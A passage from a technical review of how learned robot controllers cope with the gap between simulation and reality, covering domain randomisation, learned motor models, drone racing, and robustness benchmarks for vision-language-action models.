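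The team also compared network designs. The main policy was a recurrent network, which has memory. Two versions whose policy had no memory reached medians of only 3.5 and 3. However, the team ran these trials at different times, and repairs had changed the hand in between.

Some failures came from conditions outside the simulated range. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. A sphere never made more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the team had not varied the parameters for rolling. An eight-sided prism reached a median of 5 rotations in a row, but only after further training with a simulated prism.

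### Ranges that grow during training

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomisation. Training begins in a single simulator with calibrated values, so every range has zero width. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the others from their ranges as usual.
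2. Run the policy and record how many targets it reaches.
3. After 240 results for that end of the range, take the average. If it is at least 20, move the end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards.

These test runs alternate at random with ordinary training runs. The ranges widen only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them, and by the end of training simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s². The researchers summarise the width of the ranges by an entropy,

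$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of the range for parameter $i$ and $d$ is the number of parameters. For the block task, the entropy was at most −0.348 with hand-picked ranges and 0.393 for the longest automatic run. The difference of 0.741 means that the average range was at least $e^{0.741}\approx2.1$ times as wide.

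Widening ranges can't produce effects that the simulator lacks. The team therefore added a second network with random weights, redrawn for every episode. It pushes on the object, and its output also replaces part of each command:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

The share $\alpha$ can differ between joints, so one finger may follow the policy's commands much less closely than the others. The policy therefore trains on many kinds of faulty actuation without anyone having to model them.

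The block task shows what the wider ranges achieved. Each hardware result comes from ten trials.

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, 2018 results | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Hand-picked ranges, retrained | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
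| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The 2018 policy did much worse when the team ran it again. They had since improved both the simulator and the hand, but a new simulator can't change how a fixed policy performs on hardware. The drop must therefore come from the physical set-up, perhaps partly from chance. The hand now had more rubber on the fingertips, new tendon tensioners and different torque limits. The drop weakens the earlier comparison of network designs, since changes to the hand can apparently produce differences as large as those attributed to memory.

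The retrained policy with hand-picked ranges is a fairer baseline than the old policy because it had the same network and training time as the policy in the next row. It scored slightly higher than that policy in simulation, where it had the advantage of being tested on the hand-picked ranges, but far lower on the real hand.

For the Rubik's cube, an ordinary solver computed the moves and the policy only had to carry them out. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied the same scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled cube.

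| Policy | Sensing of the cube's faces | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. The best policy trained for several months and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

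As well as wide ranges, the method used a more accurate model of the tendons and joints, which raised the mean number of rotations from 4.8 to 14.3 in a simplified version of the task. The cameras also needed randomisation. A vision network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

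### Learning the motors from real data

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues put more effort into simulating the joints of ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. A standard physics model suits the robot's stiff links and good bearings, but the joints are harder to model because each has a motor that acts through a spring, with its own software and delays. An earlier physical model of such a joint had nearly a hundred parameters.

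They trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its current position error and velocity and those from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. They collected data by having the robot move its feet in waves of varying height and frequency while someone pushed it. All 12 joints have the same type of motor, so less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million samples. The learned motor model then supplied the torques in simulation, where the policy trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions.

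The motor model's average torque error was 0.74 Nm on held-out recordings, compared with 3.55 Nm for a model that assumes an ideal motor with instant response. The error rose about 30 per cent, to 0.97 Nm, on recordings of the trained policies. These policies moved the robot in ways that the motor data covered less well, but the model remained accurate enough.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained two more policies by the same procedure, one with the ideal motor and one with a physical model that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither could take one step on the real robot without falling. The policy with the learned motor model followed speed commands with an average error of 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent in simulation. A separate high-speed policy reached 1.5 m/s, 25 per cent faster than the robot's previous record. The researchers note that other engineers had already used an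 accurate physical model and randomisation to transfer walking policies to Minitaur, a four-legged robot with simpler motors, so the comparison does not show that every physical motor model would fail.

A third policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried. These successes came after the team had seen the policy run on the robot and relaxed a limit on joint speed. Even without that adjustment, nine out of nine would be weak evidence of reliability, since a policy that succeeds 72 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of the same result.

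### Walking on unfamiliar ground

Later teams trained legged robots to infer ground conditions from their own motion. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee and colleagues (2020) first trained a teacher policy in simulation with information that the real robot lacks, such as the shape of the terrain, the friction and the contact forces. The teacher could learn quickly because it had direct access to the causes of its successes and failures. The researchers then trained a student policy to reproduce the teacher's actions from a recent history of joint and body measurements. Only the student ran on the robot, and it had to infer the ground conditions from those measurements.

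The simulated ground was always rigid, with hills, steps and stairs. Yet the student walked on mud, snow and loose rubble, and through thick vegetation and running water, without cameras.

*RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (Kumar et al., 2021) uses a similar split for the smaller A1 robot. In the first stage, one network compresses the true load, friction, motor strength and terrain height into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with these numbers as an extra input. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate these numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. On the robot, the policy uses this estimate because the true values are unavailable.

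The A1 crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in the reported trials. It descended steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent, although it had not trained on stairs or ground that gives way.

### Racing drones and their residual models

Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured their simulator's errors on the real course. Their system, Swift, flew a quadcopter through seven gates using only its on-board camera and motion sensors. After training the policy in simulation, the team flew the drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They fitted one residual model to the errors in the drone's estimate of its position, and another to the difference between its simulated and measured accelerations. They then trained the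 policy further in a simulator that included both models.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. If Swift and its opponents were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21 per cent of the time, so the wins alone don't prove that Swift was the better racer. But they show that the policy could fly at champion level on a real course.

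Swift's transfer was narrow, however, because the corrections came from that same course. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the system can fail if its surroundings look different from how they did during training. Swift had also not learned to continue after a crash, which the human pilots could sometimes do.

### Newer work on humanoids and contact

Aljalbout and colleagues list the control of two-legged robots among the more recent successes of simulating thousands of robots in parallel. One example is *ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate athletic human movements. The researchers recorded the real robot's motion under the trained policies, then trained a network to adjust the simulated commands so that the simulator reproduced the recordings. They then trained the policies again in the corrected simulator. Like Swift, the policies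 had benefited from data on the machine and floor used in the test, so their success is little evidence of how they would handle unanticipated shifts.

For manipulation, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested whether a robot arm pushes a box more reliably when its policy receives an estimate of the box's physical properties. They call these properties the context. It consists of the box's mass and its friction with the tool and the table, and in a harder version also its centre of mass. A network estimates the context from recent steps of the current episode, and the researchers compared three ways of training it:

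- It learns to output the true parameters, which the simulator knows.
- It learns a summary that helps a second network predict the next state.
- It learns whatever summary improves the policy's own training objective.

The tests on the real arm covered every combination of three table surfaces and four boxes, with five episodes per combination, or 60 for each trained policy. A push succeeded if the box ended within 3 cm of its target. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

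| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Simulation, varied centre of mass | Real arm, varied centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 93 | 69 | 68 | 32 |
| Estimate of true parameters | 97 | 71 | 67 | 33 |
| Summary for predicting the next state | 99 | 78 | 78 | 48 |
| Summary from the policy's objective | 97 | 78 | 59 | 31 |
| True parameters given | 97 | – | 95 | – |

When the centre of mass varied, access to the true parameters raised success in simulation from 68 to 95 per cent. None of the estimators achieved the full gain. Learning to predict the next state worked best on average. One of the three runs that used the policy's objective failed even in simulation.

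The policy without context received only the current positions and its last command, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of an explicit context from the benefit of having any history. A recurrent policy like OpenAI's would have been a useful fourth comparison.

Even the best method lost 21 points on the real arm in the easier version and 30 in the harder one. Unfamiliar masses can't explain these losses, because all real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 grams, within the simulated range of 100 to 1,000 grams. Other possible causes include friction and contact effects that the simulator represents poorly.

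### Why walking transfers more readily than handling objects

A walking robot mainly has to control its own body, whose dimensions and approximate masses are in the design files. ANYmal's largest modelling problem was its motors, and engineers could record their behaviour directly. A robot hand or arm must also move an object that it influences only through contact. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simplified contact models can produce false internal forces and unstable grasps, errors that are particularly damaging in manipulation.

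The blind walking policies needed only joint angles and body motion, but controlling a hand requires data on the object's position. In the Rubik's cube experiment, replacing the cube's built-in sensors with cameras reduced the mean number of completed moves from 26.8 to 12.8.

Mistakes are also often easier to recover from in walking. A robot whose foot slips can find another foothold at the next step, and Hwangbo and colleagues' robot could stand up after a fall, whereas dropping the cube ends the trial. In terms of the recoverability condition for imitation learning, one wrong action by the hand can forfeit the rest of the run.

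Published success rates exaggerate the contrast because the tasks have different standards for success. A hand that completes each move with probability 0.963 finishes 43 moves in a row only 20 per cent of the time. Pushing a box is a better comparison because the task is short and the arm can't drop the box. Even in that task, the policy without context missed the target in 31 per cent of real episodes with the simpler boxes. This supports the view that contact with objects is a real obstacle, although getting a box within 3 cm of a target is also a stricter test than staying upright.

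Nor does walking transfer easily under all conditions. With the wrong motor model, ANYmal couldn't take one step.

### How unfamiliar the tested conditions were

Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several rotations and flips under each condition. The team did not count successes or failures, so these tests show only that the policy could sometimes work despite the disturbances.

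Hwangbo and colleagues used their walking policies unchanged for more than three months. During that time the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. They report robust performance throughout but, again, give no failure rate for each change.

The table sorts these and other changes into the three grades of unanticipated shift, based on the published training ranges. The grade is an estimate where a team did not measure the change.

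| Change on hardware | What training had covered | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes with different fillings | Masses across the tested range | None for mass | 31 to 78 per cent success |
| 2 kg added to ANYmal | Link masses varied by 15 per cent | Probably none | Kept working |
| Glove on the hand | Varied friction and geometry | None or one | Some successes |
| Poking the cube | Random forces | None or one | Some successes |
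| Speed command of 1.23 m/s | Commands up to 1 m/s | One | Reached 1.2 m/s |
| Stiffer spring in ANYmal | A single type of spring | One | Kept working |
| Tied fingers | Separate joint limits, no ties | Three | Some successes |
| Blanket over the hand | Varied lighting and cameras, no cover | Three | Some successes |
| Screw hole in the hand | No holes | Three | Block got stuck |
| Mud, snow and vegetation | Rigid ground only | Three | Kept walking |

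None of these tests isolates grade two, a new combination of familiar factors. Domain randomisation usually draws each parameter independently, so training already includes many combinations. The grade-three results are mixed, and most come from demonstrations rather than counted trials.

### Memory or resemblance

A policy may succeed under untrained conditions because it uses its memory to learn about the changed system while running. Alternatively, the change may resemble something in the randomised training, so the policy needs no new behaviour. For example, a glove changes friction, and a poke applies an external force.

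Direct evidence that the policy uses its memory comes only from simulation. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials and found that the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. Erasing the policy's memory after the tenth flip slowed the next one again. A small network given the memory's contents predicted whether the cube was larger than average with over 80 per cent accuracy. For mass, its accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

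In another test they locked a random joint partway through. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, as you would expect from a policy that adapts. But a locked joint may not have been entirely new to the policy, since the random network in training could already make individual joints respond poorly.

In these hardware tests, memory alone was not enough. The 2018 policy had memory, but its median still fell from 13 rotations to 2 on the modified hand. Two other policies had memory and equal training time. On the same hand, the one trained with hand-picked ranges reached a median of 1 rotation, while the one trained with automatic ranges reached 11.5 because of the breadth of its training. Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policies coped with the new spring using only a short window of recent joint states, so long memory isn't always necessary.

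The two explanations can also work together, because inferring the current setting from memory helps only if roughly the right actions were learned in some training setting. A leg caught in a bush may produce sensor readings much like those from a leg caught on a simulated step, and lifting the foot higher helps in both cases. The hand, by contrast, did not learn to free a block from a screw hole in any simulated setting.

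Kumar and colleagues came closest to separating the explanations on hardware. When they removed the network that estimates the eight numbers, the robot did worse in unfamiliar conditions. However, their policy had learned to depend on that input, so removing it may have hurt performance more than training without it from the start would have. A cleaner test would be to train policies with and without memory on the same ranges, then count failures on the robot under measured changes inside and outside those ranges. OpenAI's two studies each did part of this. The first compared policies with and without memory on an undisturbed hand, and the second tested only a policy with memory under disturbances.

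## Demonstration-trained robots tested under altered conditions

Most of the robots in the previous section learned by trial and error in a simulator. Many developers of general-purpose robot arms instead train them on recordings of people operating robots. These developers often use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions.

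### From recordings to actions

Developers usually start from a network that has already learned to relate images and text from web data. They train it on demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform. This is behaviour cloning, so its errors can compound as described earlier. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely tested open model, predicts the next eight actions at once. Its training minimises

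$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{8}\left\|a_k-\hat a_k(o,\ell)\right\|_1\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ the current observation, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_k$ the recorded actions and $\hat a_k$ the predicted ones. The robot carries out all eight actions before the network receives new images. At 20 commands per second, that takes 0.4 seconds.

Other VLAs output actions one token at a time, as a language model outputs text, or gradually refine random noise into a sequence of actions. World-action models, a related family, also learn to predict how the scene will change. All these methods can learn to rely on a misleading cue if it holds throughout the demonstrations.

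### Why LIBERO scores say little about shift

Researchers commonly compare these policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023. It has four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The best policies succeed in more than 95 per cent of episodes, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) points out that the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. A high score therefore shows that a policy can repeat a task in nearly the same conditions as its demonstrations.

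*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that carried out the original grasp after the target object had been removed, or went to the target's usual place after the target had been moved. They followed almost the same path when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. These examples suggest memorisation, but they don't prove it or show how common it is.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured such failures on a larger scale, using 10,030 generated variants of the LIBERO tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for π0 and π0-FAST, two models from the company Physical Intelligence, and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT before and after further training on altered scenes.

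| Change | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 61.0 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 73.2 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background texture | 81.4 | 73.2 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
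| All variants | 53.6 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The further training used more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. It raised the success rate under camera changes by 37.2 percentage points, but the policy still failed in most episodes with an altered starting pose.

A wrist camera also made a large difference. Under changes to the main camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 56.4 per cent of episodes, and one without it succeeded in 10.4 per cent. Moving the main camera does not change the wrist camera's view, so the policy keeps one familiar input.

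Tolerance of reworded instructions is harder to interpret. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate in the object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the policy tended to fetch the original object. The policy therefore tolerated new wording at least partly because its actions didn't depend on the instruction. If each training scene is paired with only one task, a policy can predict the recorded actions from the scene alone.

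OpenVLA-OFT was also tested on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 per cent of normal episodes, 80 per cent with one change and 60 per cent with another. If the two losses were independent, the success rate with both changes would be $0.80\times0.60/0.95$, or about 51 per cent. The measured success rates were consistently lower than this formula predicts. Tests of single changes can therefore overestimate how well a policy performs under several changes at once.

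Newer models do better, though no like-for-like scores are available for them on the full LIBERO-Plus set. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tested fourteen policies on 8,000 altered cases, 70 per cent of them from LIBERO-Plus and the rest from a related benchmark. Before any further changes to these cases, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 64.3 per cent of them. Three newer models did best, with MolmoAct2 at 80.3 per cent, DM0.5 at 79.8 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 at 79.7.

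### Changes to the robot's own setup

The LIBERO-Plus changes mostly affect the scene, but the robot's setup can change too, as cameras get knocked, calibration drifts and grippers wear. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every task the same and altered only the robot's setup, in eleven ways and at five severities. They tested nine models with 500 episodes per condition, 881,500 episodes in all. With the setup unaltered, the models succeeded in 83.8 to 97.6 per cent of episodes.

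For the eight models tested on all four suites, average success fell from 93.2 per cent to 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 per cent at the five severity levels, from lowest to highest. The table gives the average success for each change at the middle severity level.

| Change | Middle severity | Highest severity | Success at middle severity, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved | 20° around the scene, distance × or ÷ 1.2 | 50°, × or ÷ 1.6 | 44.8 |
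| Main camera turned | 10° | 25° | 59.6 |
| Robot base moved and turned | 5 cm, 10° | 15 cm, 25° | 69.2 |
| Movements rotated by miscalibration | 10° | 25° | 75.2 |
| Main camera's field of view | 8° | 18° | 77.7 |
| Control rate, normally 20 per second | 50 per second | 100 per second | 78.6 |
| Table height | 4 cm | 10 cm | 84.6 |
| Size of gripper pads | 15% | 25% | 84.6 |
| Wrist camera moved and turned | 10 mm, 4° | 30 mm, 15° | 89.0 |
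| Strength of movements | 20% | 50% | 90.8 |
| Noise in the reported arm position | 10 mm, 2° | 50 mm, 8° | 93.1 |

At the highest severity, miscalibration did the most damage, reducing success to 27.9 per cent. This ranking depends partly on the sizes chosen for each level, because the severity levels aren't comparable between rows. The control rates are also out of order, since the most harmful rate, 5 commands per second, is at the fourth level and reduced success to 15.3 per cent.

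Cui and colleagues checked that the altered tasks were still possible. For miscalibration, they replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added to cancel the fault. These runs succeeded about as often as ordinary replays, so a controller that corrected for the fault could have done the task. In 5 per cent of the camera episodes, a needed object was out of view, but success rates also fell sharply in conditions where every object stayed visible.

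The number of episodes makes the results look more precise than they are. At middle severity, treating all 168,000 episodes as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 76.5 to 76.9 per cent. But the episodes cover only 40 tasks, and episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating each task as one unit widens the interval to 74.2 to 78.9 per cent. All the tests use one simulated arm, with one fault at a time.

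### Visual training and faults outside the image

Two of the nine models, the standard OpenVLA-OFT and a version trained further on LIBERO-Plus scenes, share an architecture, which allows a closer test of what the extra training achieves. The table gives their success rates in per cent, averaged over all five severity levels.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | With LIBERO-Plus training |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
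| Main camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Field of view | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera moved and turned | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Movements rotated by miscalibration | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Control rate | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| Robot base moved and turned | 58.9 | 60.8 |

The training helped with the main camera, which the training scenes had varied, and changed every other result by at most about 2 points. Those other results include the wrist camera fault, which is also visual but affects a camera the training scenes had not varied.

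Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern in a pilot study with their own training data. They replayed LIBERO demonstrations under random camera positions and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the resulting data. Success under camera changes rose to at least 95 per cent in two suites, but faults that leave the image unchanged were as harmful as before. The fine-tuned policy did worse on unaltered long tasks, which brought its overall score below the original policy's.

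### Why absolute poses resisted miscalibration

Most of these models output a displacement, such as 2 cm to the left, but X-VLA outputs an absolute pose, which is a target position and orientation for the gripper. X-VLA succeeded in 96.8 per cent of episodes with rotated movements, compared with 97.6 per cent under normal conditions. The next best of the eight models, Cosmos Policy, succeeded in 78.1 per cent.

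An absolute target lets the controller keep correcting the remaining error. Suppose the arm covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance at each step, but a fault rotates each movement by an angle $\varphi$. The distance to a fixed target is then multiplied at each step by

$$\sqrt{1-2\alpha\cos\varphi+\alpha^2}$$

In one recorded sequence, the simulated arm covered about 17 per cent of a requested displacement in one step. With $\alpha=0.17$ and the largest tested rotation, 25°, the remaining error is multiplied by 0.85 at each step, compared with 0.83 without the fault, so a 10 cm error shrinks to less than 1 mm in 30 steps. If the arm instead follows a fixed list of displacements adding up to 10 cm, the same rotation leaves it 4.3 cm from the target. A policy that outputs displacements can correct some of this error when it receives new images, but those images show the arm off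 its usual course.

This explanation is plausible, but X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data and in how many actions it predicts at once, so Cui and colleagues call the link an association. The protection also has limits. The fault rotated the arm's movements but did not affect X-VLA's choice of target. When the main camera moved, the policy had to choose targets from unfamiliar images, and success fell to 29.5 per cent. X-VLA also depends on the arm's reported position. When that reading was noisiest, its success fell by 19.9 points, while no other model lost more than 4.

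Timing learned from demonstrations can also fail when the control rate changes. At 5 commands per second, each command acts for longer, and the arm covered about 64 per cent of the requested displacement instead of 17, so it overshot. OpenVLA-OFT also went 1.6 seconds between images instead of 0.4, and its success rate fell to 10 per cent of normal. Restoring the 0.4-second interval raised it to 80 per cent of normal, while allowing four times as long for the task raised it only to 21 per cent.

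### Changes in the middle of a task

In the tests so far, the altered condition is present from the start. Zhang and colleagues instead introduced it when the gripper came close to an object. They ran each of the 8,000 cases twice, with identical actions up to that point. One run then continued unchanged, while the other introduced one of eight changes, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle.

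Changing the test conditions reduced success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across the fourteen policies. SmolVLA's rate fell the least, but it had succeeded in only 26.1 per cent of the undisturbed runs, and it failed after a change in more than half of the cases it had solved without one. MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate after a change, 66.9 per cent, but still failed in a fifth of the cases it had solved without one. Moving the target was the most damaging change for eleven policies.

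For three policies, they also compared a camera shift during the task with the same shift from the start:

| Policy | No shift | Shift from the start | Shift during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did better when they began with the familiar view. X-VLA's drop in performance therefore comes mostly from the unfamiliar view rather than from the sudden change. Timing may matter more for other changes, because a robot already reaching for an object has to abandon its movement when the object moves.

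Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions between images for four policies, and a mid-task change lowered success by at least 11.1 percentage points at every setting. More frequent images helped OpenVLA-OFT at the slow control rate, but X-VLA did better after a change when it received images less often. It succeeded 39.2 per cent of the time with an image every 16 actions and 10.8 per cent with one every two.

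### When the task needs a new movement

A policy can often handle a new colour or background with the movements it already knows, but a new object may require a different grasp. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*. They gave π0.5 one demonstration of each of ten long LIBERO tasks, then let it practise by trial and error. Its average success rate was zero without a demonstration, 33.5 per cent after training to imitate the demonstration, and 91.2 per cent after practice.

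The practised policies kept most of their success when colours, textures or instructions changed. Other changes defeated them:

- When two objects swapped places, success fell from an average of 88.7 per cent to zero in all five tasks tested.
- When a differently shaped version replaced the target object, average success fell from 92.5 to 29.0 per cent over four tasks. One policy kept 90.7 per cent, while two fell to 2.7 and 2.0 per cent.
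- When a different kind of object replaced the target, both the cloned and the practised policies failed.

Swapping positions doesn't necessarily require a new kind of grasp, so those zeros suggest that the policies had tied their movements to particular places. Kowshik and colleagues reduced this dependence by gradually spreading out the starting positions during practice. Without any new demonstrations, the policy recovered most of the robustness that 50 demonstrations gave. This improvement required practice in the new positions, so it is not zero-shot transfer.

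### Tests in real rooms

In *π0.5: A Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization*, Physical Intelligence (2025) tested a mobile robot in three real homes that were not in its training data. A simulated kitchen, by contrast, varies only in the ways its programmers chose. The robot put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, among other chores. Its training included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first training stage came from other sources, such as other types of robot and web images.

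The company also increased the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104, and performance in unseen rooms rose. At 104, the policy did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test rooms. This is the strongest evidence here that training on data from many homes can make up for missing data from the place of use. But the number of unseen homes is still small. A robot that can work in only half of all homes would have a one in eight chance of working in three chosen at random, no matter how many trials it ran in each.

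Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separated the effect of data variety from that of data quantity. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, in tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse. The policies were specialized and much smaller than a VLA. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Beyond a certain number of demonstrations per environment or object, additional demonstrations hardly helped.

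On this evidence, 1,600 demonstrations should be more useful spread across 32 rooms (50 in each) than across two (800 in each). Lin and colleagues tested the advice on two further tasks, for which four people collected the data in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials in new environments with unseen objects.

Newer comparisons use more careful trial procedures. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one, using about 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Operators ran the real trials in random order without knowing which policy they were running. After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies were more robust to changed conditions and needed less data to learn a new task.

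*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks and compare two policies at a time without knowing which was which. It used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven general-purpose policies under conditions their developers had not selected. It did not measure how much any particular change reduced each policy's performance.

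The real-robot part of Kowshik and colleagues' study is much smaller. A two-armed robot practised two tasks, the harder one for five to six hours, and the researchers tested each policy in 15 trials. Success rose from 40 to 67 per cent on one task and from 27 to 80 per cent on the other. With 15 trials, an observed rate of 80 per cent is consistent with a true rate from about 52 to 96 per cent.

### Broader familiarity or trained axes

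These results have two possible interpretations. Training on broad data may leave few real situations unfamiliar to a policy, or it may make the policy robust only to the kinds of variation in that data.

The tests in real rooms support the first reading. The recordings from 104 homes contained different worktops, drawers, lights and clutter, so nobody had to list the ways in which the homes differ. Collecting data in more places can therefore prepare a policy for factors that its developers never thought of, which randomising a list of simulator parameters can't do. Lin and colleagues' results also support this reading, since variety improved performance where repetition did not.

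LIBERO-RIG supports the second reading, and its comparison of two versions of OpenVLA-OFT is better controlled than any comparison between different models. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds to this evidence. Across its 22 kinds of change set before the task starts, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2 per cent, and a version without that data averaged 59.3. In the category that includes camera changes, the version with that data scored slightly lower, at 45.0 against 49.7 per cent. The camera gain may therefore hold only for viewpoints similar to those in training. However, this benchmark tests only eight tasks, so small differences mean little.

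Some results suggest that broad training can also help under conditions that nobody varied on purpose. In LIBERO-RIG, π0.5 kept 78 per cent of its normal success rate under miscalibration and 81 per cent when the base moved, while the older π0 kept 71 and 67 per cent. Both models come from the same company, and π0.5 had broader training data, but they also differ in other ways, and π0.5 did slightly worse than π0 when the wrist camera moved. The pretraining data for π0.5 also came from many robots, whose cameras and controllers probably differed, so it may already have included similar variation.

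The two readings agree about factors that vary across the training environments but disagree about those that stay fixed, and the theory of invariance gives no reason to expect robustness when the fixed ones change. Furniture and lighting vary across a hundred homes, but if the same model of robot records in all of them, its camera mount, control rate and gripper pads hardly vary. A developer could vary these during recording by remounting cameras or fitting worn pads. LIBERO-RIG has tested such faults only in simulation, and the tests in unseen homes changed the rooms and objects but not the robot. How well a broadly trained policy performs on a worn or badly calibrated robot in an unfamiliar home therefore remains largely unmeasured.

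## Learned controllers in industrial plants

Factories and data centres run for months at a time, so equipment wears, sensors drift and seasons change during a trial, even if nobody planned to test these changes. These plants already have local controllers, each of which holds one quantity, such as the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit, at a target called the setpoint. The usual type is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Fixed rules or human operators choose the setpoints. Some of the learned controllers described here took over only the choice of setpoints, while others operated fans and valves directly.

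### Why plant logs contain so little information

A controller that works well hides the effects of its own actions. Let $x$ be the amount by which the air in front of a row of servers is too warm, and $u$ the extra fan speed. Suppose that

$$x_{t+1}=0.9x_t-0.5u_t+w_t$$

where $w$ is a random disturbance, and that the existing controller always sets $u_t=0.8x_t$. The log then shows $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+w_t$. A model in which the fan has no effect, $0.5x$, fits the log as well as the true one. So does $0.1x+0.5u$, in which the fan heats the air. More records made under the same rule cannot separate these models, and a learner that trusted either of the false ones would turn the fan off.

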